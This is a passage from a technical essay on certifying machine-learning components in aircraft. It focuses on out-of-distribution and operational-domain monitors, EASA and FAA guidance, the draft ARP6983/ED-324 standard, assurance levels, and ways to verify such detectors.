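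A developer who checks ranges in flight and distributions once a month can reasonably claim to meet EXP-05 without an OOD detector. That could be weak protection, since the ODD monitor in the runway experiment rejected images the model got right at nearly the same rate as images it got wrong.

### What the objectives leave open

EXP-05 to EXP-08 contain no detection rate, false-alarm rate or time limit. Only EXP-07 has an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's term for a method it expects to accept, and that method adds little beyond the instruction to compute a confidence level. EASA says it will complete these methods as work progresses on research projects, certification projects and industry standards.

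Conventional monitors have no single permitted error rate either, so the missing numbers are less of a problem than they may seem. A system that suggests a cruising altitude can tolerate far more missed detections than one that lands the aircraft. An ODD monitor on an airliner is part of an aircraft system, so the general safety rules apply to it even where the Concept Paper omits something.

| | Conventional sensor monitor | ODD monitor under EXP-05 to EXP-08 |
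|---|---|---|
| What it must detect | Failures identified in the safety analysis | Inputs outside the ODD in range or distribution |
| Permitted missed detections | Derived from the severity class and the sensor's failure rate | No figure, and usually no known rate of novel inputs from which to derive one |
| False alarms | As unlikely as current technology allows, with no fixed maximum | No requirement in these objectives |
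| Time to alarm | Early enough to prevent the worst outcome | No requirement in these objectives |
| Hidden failure of the monitor | Limits on the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks | No separate requirement, so the general rules apply |
| Accepted way to show coverage | FMEA and fault tree | None specified for EXP-05 |
| Recording of results | Depends on the system | Required by EXP-08 |
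| Status | Certification rules in force, with established guidance | Guidance that EASA does not regard as definitive |

The rows on missed detections and coverage matter most. If the rules give no rate for a vane monitor, its developer can calculate one by accepted methods, but neither EXP-05 nor any accepted method provides a way to calculate one for novel inputs.

A stricter objective might not help. If EASA required every OOD detector to catch 99.9% of novel inputs, the result would depend mainly on which novel inputs developers chose for the test.

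### Guidance, proposals and rules

Issue 02 is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the objectives to a project before any of them becomes a rule, through a Certification Review Item, a document for dealing with a particular issue in one certification project.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, report that EASA has already applied the Concept Paper to the first applications from several manufacturers and suppliers. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but do not name the projects or describe their monitors. EASA's own worked examples include a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. These are demonstrators to which EASA and its partners applied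 parts of the guidance, so they do not show that a certified product has met EXP-05.

For now, EASA plans to keep learned components out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as accepting only components that contain no items at design assurance level (DAL) A or B. EASA also restricts early applications to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before installation and the model stays fixed in service.

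On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, the next step towards binding rules. EASA drafted it in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves EASA to apply them in aviation through its own rules. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

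Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. The notice is therefore still a non-binding proposal. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, makes Issue 02 the basis for the rulemaking, so the monitoring objectives will probably carry over in some form.

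On 3 June 2026, EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", including operations with no human present. EASA announced no change to the monitoring objectives, but its announcement was too brief to rule one out.

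Removing the human would make an ODD alarm more important. A system that assists a pilot can mark its output as unreliable and leave the pilot to handle the problem. With nobody on board or watching remotely, the alarm has to start a safe alternative by itself, and a false alarm would also start it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes one of EASA's ideas for this case, an independent oversight system that replaces human monitoring.

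The same post explains why the ODD is so central to EASA's approach. Engineers can trace each line of conventional software to a requirement, but not the numbers inside a neural network. EASA accepts the ODD as a "proxy" for that traceability. The developer shows that the system works within declared boundaries instead of explaining each output by a rule. This approach relies heavily on the monitor, because evidence about behaviour inside the boundaries is of little use if the monitor cannot detect when the aircraft has left them.

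In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority might ask a developer, including how the developer will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. The paper gives no minimum standard for the answer.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

Regulators often leave detailed methods to industry committees and then accept the resulting standard as a way to comply. DO-178, the software standard, works this way in the United States and Europe. In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

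*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA in August 2025, sets out the scope of the draft standard. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models trained offline by supervised learning. It applies only up to DAL C, so developers cannot use it for a learned component that the safety assessment assigns to level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. This limit also affects monitors that are themselves learned models.

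The draft adds a second development process, for the model, to the usual one. Developers write requirements for the learned component, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. They then implement it on aircraft hardware and show that it still performs as it did after training. The committee defines a boundary around the model or models and the data processing they need, so that the existing standards can continue to apply to everything outside it.

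The committee treats sensors and processors as ordinary hardware that fails at random. It equates the model's safety with its performance, so the model must meet its performance thresholds and the system must be able to tolerate the remaining errors. Novel inputs are neither hardware failures nor covered by the performance figure, so the approach depends on some other safeguard to keep them away from the model or make its errors harmless.

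An ODD monitor could do that, but the presentation does not mention one. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft's main processes in more detail, and none of those processes is specifically for monitoring the ODD in flight. They do list operational monitoring among the areas where the uncertainty of learned models makes them harder to integrate with conventional systems. A developer could presumably write a monitor into the component's requirements or assign it to the surrounding system, and then verify it like any other function. Verification would show that the monitor meets its specification, but the developer and the authority would still have to decide whether the specification covers the inputs that matter.

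The document has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

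The delay affects EASA directly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time to support its rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to reflect a wide range of industry practice and real certification projects, but there are still few such projects.

### The US position

The FAA has a different objection. It worries that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they actually install. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each system:

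- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over all valid input values

Applicants would then provide evidence that the installed system meets those requirements. The FAA counts any output for an input outside the ODD as unintended behaviour, which would include correct outputs. The six characteristics do not include a monitor's detection rate, but an authority that wants measurements of the installed system seems likely to ask for that rate if the safety case relies on a monitor.

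EASA and the FAA could require different evidence for the same monitor, because EASA's objectives establish that a monitor should exist, while the FAA's characteristics concern how well the model works. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without an agreed process, manufacturers may have to certify their systems twice, and the cost could keep learned models off aircraft altogether. They want both authorities to recognise the joint standard once it is published, and to accept each other's findings under an existing US-European safety agreement.

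The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety takes an incremental approach, starting with models that do not change after installation and functions whose failure would do little harm. It uses existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate. When a project needs something new, the applicant and the FAA agree on it in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's Certification Review Item.

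Collins Aerospace has been through this process with a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how to show compliance. Collins and the FAA chose a function at DAL D, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Being only a small part of a larger system did not entitle the network to any relief from the usual assurance requirements.

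This is a precedent for certifying a learned model, but a limited one for monitoring novel inputs. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation. The network's developers can presumably run that algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for any combination of inputs, including those no aircraft has flown. They can then use it to fill gaps in the data and to test the network just inside and outside its limits. No such algorithm exists for detecting people or runways in camera images.

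A US government research project that ran from 2021 to 2024 found similar gaps. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examined existing verification methods and run-time assurance, and recommends new standards specific to AI and more research on real-time monitoring.

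## Can the monitor itself be a learned model?

A monitor can justify the use of a less reliable function, because an error then does harm only if the monitor misses it. Safety engineers call this reduction in risk the monitor's credit. Suppose a learned function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, as for a hazardous failure. The monitor may miss at most

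10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

of the errors, so it must catch 99.99% of them in time.

Smaller amounts of credit are much easier to demonstrate. The table shows how many independent errors the monitor would have to catch, without missing any, to support each detection rate with 95% confidence.

| Errors caught in time | Harmful errors per flight hour | Errors to observe | Flight hours to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
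| 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 29 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 299 | 299,000 |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁷ | about 30,000 | 30 million |

Simulation could supply errors faster, if the simulated errors resemble real ones. The three monitors in the runway experiment together rejected 48% of the images the model got wrong, which would only about halve the rate of harmful errors.

### Assurance levels for a function and its monitor

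The developer also has to assign a design assurance level (DAL) to the function and to the monitor, since either could contain a design error. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) gives the general principles. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the detailed rules have moved to a companion guide, ARP4761A.

If the function alone could cause a failure, it takes the full level for that failure's severity. If the failure requires errors in both the function and an independent monitor, the developer has more choice:

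| Severity | Function alone | Function and independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A and the other at C or higher, or both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B and the other at D or higher, or both at C |

Fenn and colleagues say that when a failure would be catastrophic, a typical choice is to assign level A to a simple monitor and level C to a complex function.

The rules require two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the function and the monitor have different requirements, so that one wrong requirement does not cause both to fail. Item development independence means that their software or hardware differs enough that one design error is unlikely to affect both. If the function and the monitor share a part, such as a software library, that part must meet the level the function would have needed without a monitor.

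A developer can claim the reduction in assurance level only once. If a separate navigation system has already justified lowering a landing camera from level A to level C, a monitor inside the camera system cannot lower it again. Fenn and colleagues add that a level A monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the function may disable the monitor. They think separating the monitor from the function could meet the second requirement, but doubt that anyone can show that a monitor meets the first for a learned function.

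### The regress

A learned function needs a monitor because nobody can show how it will behave on inputs unlike its training data. A learned monitor has the same problem, since its training data do not determine the score it gives those inputs. A second learned monitor added to check the first would also have this problem.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) goes no higher than DAL C, so a learned monitor could not be the level A or B component that a catastrophic failure requires. For a hazardous failure, a learned function and a learned monitor could both be at level C if they were independent. The FAA also treats the loss of a failure warning as a separate failure condition, and classes it as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Major failures usually require level C, so a learned monitor that warns the crew would normally start at the highest level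 the draft allows.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues argue in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) that a learned detector needs even more rigorous engineering than the model it checks.

There are two reasons to think the regress can stop. One is that a monitor's task can be easier than that of the model it monitors. The monitor can reject inputs the model would have handled correctly, as long as it does so rarely enough for the aircraft to remain useful. It therefore doesn't have to find the exact boundary between inputs the model gets right and wrong.

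The other reason applies to detectors that measure distance. If a nearest-neighbour detector compares altitude, speed and camera angle with stored examples, its developer knows without testing that any input far from all of them will get a high score. The argument fails when the detector measures distance between a network's features, because the network may compute familiar features from an unfamiliar picture.

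### The EASA and Daedalean study

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned avionics, studied these questions together from July 2020 to May 2021. Their example was a neural network that finds other aircraft in camera images, with conventional software that links its detections into tracks. Finding the aircraft can be very hard, as in one of their images where a helicopter takes up one of 12 million pixels.

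Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the updated public report on the project, propose three kinds of monitor for this system:

- checks on operating parameters such as altitude, speed, location and time of day
- checks on image quality, such as brightness and contrast, both for the whole picture and for parts of it
- a more complex detector, such as an autoencoder, that compares the image with the expected distribution

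The checks on parts of the picture matter because a camera can be blinded in one corner while the average brightness is normal. The report asks developers to quantify the remaining probability that an out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets past the monitors, but gives no figure for its own example.

It does classify the failures, which shows how much an alarm is worth:

| Failure | System advises a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
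|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, alarm given, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no alarm, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no alarm, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong detections, alarm given | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong detections, no alarm, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

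With a pilot on board, the alarm reduces the worst case from hazardous to minor, assuming the pilot keeps looking for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. On an autonomous aircraft, the alarm reduces severity by only one class, because nobody on board can take over the search.

If the network and its monitor counted as independent, both could be at level C in the pilot-advisory version. Cima and colleagues reject this and treat the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor as one unit, which needs a high assurance level that an outside safety monitor cannot reduce. In their view, the OOD detector is part of the argument that the function works, because it checks that the network's test results still apply. Developers should therefore analyse it with similar statistics.

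Cima and colleagues also criticise run-time assurance in general. A monitor that can recognise unsafe conditions may have to be as complex as the system it checks, and they think engineers would then probably get a more reliable result by putting the extra complexity into the system itself. They add that even a perfect monitor would not make the function work more often. These objections are strong for traffic detection, where checking that the sky is empty is as hard as finding the aircraft, but weaker for taxiing, where a satellite position provides a simple check. Cima and colleagues accept that run-time assurance can be valid when a simple check and a safe fallback exist, and they leave open whether later work could find a way to give credit for it.

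The public report omits the fault tree and the assurance level assignments for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how its position was applied to the example.

Since then, the main development on assurance levels has been the draft standard's limit of DAL C, but research has gone further. In July 2026, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report that uses an approach called Overarching Properties. This approach replaces a fixed list of development activities with three things the developer has to show: that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The report is not FAA policy or an approval of such a system.

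### Correct code and the right requirement

For a learned detector, it is much easier to show that the implementation is correct than that the intended behaviour is right. A nearest-neighbour detector needs only a few lines of code:

```
smallest = infinity
for each stored vector v:
    smallest = min(smallest, distance(h, v))
alarm = (smallest > threshold)
```

A programmer can verify this monitor under DO-178C like any other airborne software. It does the same amount of work for every input, so its running time is also fairly easy to bound. The same is true of a Mahalanobis detector.

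But developers can do the same for a neural network. Valot and colleagues split their helicopter weight estimator into an algorithm, designed with a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and a separate file of parameter values. Verifying both can show that the helicopter runs the network its developers trained, but not that the network estimates the weight accurately. Similarly, verifying a detector's code shows that it calculates distances correctly, without showing that a large distance means danger.

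The stored data and the threshold determine which inputs the detector rejects. In the earlier example of a frozen vane, raising the threshold delayed the alarm until the aircraft was flying about 27 knots faster, yet the detector would pass every test of the code with either threshold. To choose between the two, engineers need to know when the stall protection would activate and how many false alarms are acceptable on the aircraft.

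Cheng and colleagues propose two requirements for the set of inputs that a detector accepts:

- accepted inputs ⊆ operational domain
- accepted inputs ⊆ inputs on which the model is reliable

The symbol ⊆ means "all lie within". These requirements are hard to prove for images, so Cheng and colleagues suggest statistical tests. To judge whether the model is reliable on an accepted image, testers can make small random changes to the image and check whether the answer stays correct. To test the other requirement, they need data from outside the domain. Carmakers could collect it by first selling the sensors as a driver-assistance feature that people use in all conditions. Airliners could carry a landing camera for a few years while pilots land as usual.

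An image detector cannot check some requirements. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that is allowed to operate only in Munich. Its detector is unlikely to distinguish a street in Munich from one in another German city, though a satellite receiver could do so easily.

These tests also depend on the mix of pictures. A model that passes them could still fail on every picture of a condition missing from the mix.

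### Errors that the model and detector share

Suppose a fraction β of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, and the monitor misses a fraction m of the others. It then misses

β + (1 − β)m

of all the errors. If β is 1%, even a monitor that catches everything else can reduce one error in 1,000 hours only to one in 100,000. Reaching 10⁻⁷ would require β to be no more than one in 10,000.

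A detector that reads the model's own features is especially exposed to this problem. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues added random noise to the test images and measured how well a monitor of the network's internal values performed. Their published figures give these rates:

| Noise | Network's error rate | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 8% |
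| Light | 32% | 12% | 17% |
| Medium | 60% | 6% | 37% |
| Heavy | 82% | 6% | 46% |

As the network got worse, the monitor caught a smaller share of its errors. Under heavy noise, the monitor was about eight times as likely to reject an image the network had got right as one it had got wrong. This is probably because the monitor examines features only for runway outlines the network reports. If noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there is no outline to examine and the monitor raises no alarm.

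The experiment's OOD monitor, which works directly from the image, rejected almost every noisy image. It therefore caught all the errors but also discarded nearly all the correct answers.

A monitor that reads the model's features also undermines the case for a lower assurance level, because the network becomes part of both the function and the monitor and so needs the full level. Fenn and colleagues raise a similar objection to monitors that share the model's image processing. In an example of such processing from Cima and colleagues, software can brighten a very dark image to a normal level, but the result may contain less information than a picture taken in good light. A detector that checked only the brightened image's average brightness would miss this loss.

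A detector that shares training data with the network it monitors can fail even if it has its own features. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. If the network's training images included cones, a detector fitted to the same images would treat a cone as familiar and accept the wrong answer. Having separate teams develop the network and the detector would not remove this weakness, as is also the case with two models that do the same task.

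An OOD detector must share some data with the model, because it compares inputs with the model's training data. Developers can give it a different sensor, different features and separately checked data. But if they also give it an unrelated set of normal images, it may accept scenes that the model never trained on.

### Formal verification

Researchers have proved some properties of detectors mathematically. The simplest proof concerns a nearest-neighbour detector that works directly on its inputs. If an input changes by a distance δ, its score can fall by at most δ:

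s(x′) ≥ s(x) − δ.

If a detector's score never changes by more than its input does, an input that scores 5 against an alarm threshold of 3 will still raise an alarm after any change smaller than 2. If the detector uses a network's features, the network may magnify the change. With ten layers that could each double it, the guaranteed margin shrinks from 2 to 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

A common way to get guarantees for a learned detector is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each part of the network can reach. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses it to guarantee that a classifier's confidence stays low for small changes around a given OOD image, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images. The method becomes imprecise in deep networks because it ignores how values depend on one another. For example,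 if a network subtracts a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the result is always zero, but interval bound propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) works around this by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate network that distinguishes normal from OOD images and is easier to certify. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) calculates bounds for random noise instead of the worst possible change, but its experiment used a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, which is much smaller than camera networks for aircraft.

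*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) proves a result relating a detector's performance to assumed properties of the data distribution. To use it, a developer would have to show that real flight images have those properties.

The proofs about small changes start from an existing image. They do not guarantee that the detector will flag a new kind of scene, since that would require a mathematical description of every scene on which the model fails.

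Proofs are more useful for a few physical quantities. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 accepts any altitude within 1 metre of a stored example, and the operational design domain (ODD) runs from 20 to 50 metres. If every stored altitude lies between 21 and 49 metres, the detector cannot accept an altitude outside the ODD. A short program can check every stored altitude, which proves the first of Cheng and colleagues' requirements for altitude. This check does not prove that the model works at every accepted altitude.

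### Four ways to use a monitor

| Option | Possible credit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor without learning | Up to level A | A safe rule that engineers can write down, and often another sensor |
| Frozen detector with a verified threshold | For the specific conditions tested | Control of the stored data, false alarms, and new tests after retraining |
| Dissimilar learned monitor | Partial, and at most level C under the draft standard | Separate development, and enough independent errors to measure its detection rate |
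| Learned monitor that only informs or records | None | Data storage and review, plus work on crew alerts if pilots see the output |

Of the options here, only a monitor without learning has an established route to certification at the highest levels. Dario and colleagues note that rule-based ODD monitors can be verified and certified. But such a monitor misses any unfamiliar scene that satisfies its rules, unless it also checks the model's output against another source.

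A frozen detector could extend those rules to conditions such as fog or a dirty lens. Its developer would fix the stored data and the threshold before certification, and claim credit only for the conditions tested. Developers of conventional sensor checks similarly claim credit only for the failures listed in their analysis. The argument for a frozen detector is most convincing when it uses a few measurable properties, because engineers can then examine the data and explain the threshold.

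A dissimilar learned monitor makes most sense where no simple rule exists, for example when a thermal camera system looks for people on a landing site. Showing that it catches 90% of the monitored system's errors would need far less evidence than showing that it catches 99.99%. The existing rules on assurance levels have no category for partial credit, meaning credit for a monitor that catches only some of the errors, so the developer and the authority would have to agree on how to count it.

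Collins Aerospace came close to the last option with the fourth monitor in its taxiing system, an autoencoder that the designers did not treat as a trusted component or rely on for safety. A detector that only records cannot cause a false alarm in flight, and it can collect the evidence needed for a later claim. If the model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, ten aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce about 30 errors annually. If the detector caught them all, and somebody identified each error by other means, that could be just enough to support a claim of a 90% detection rate.
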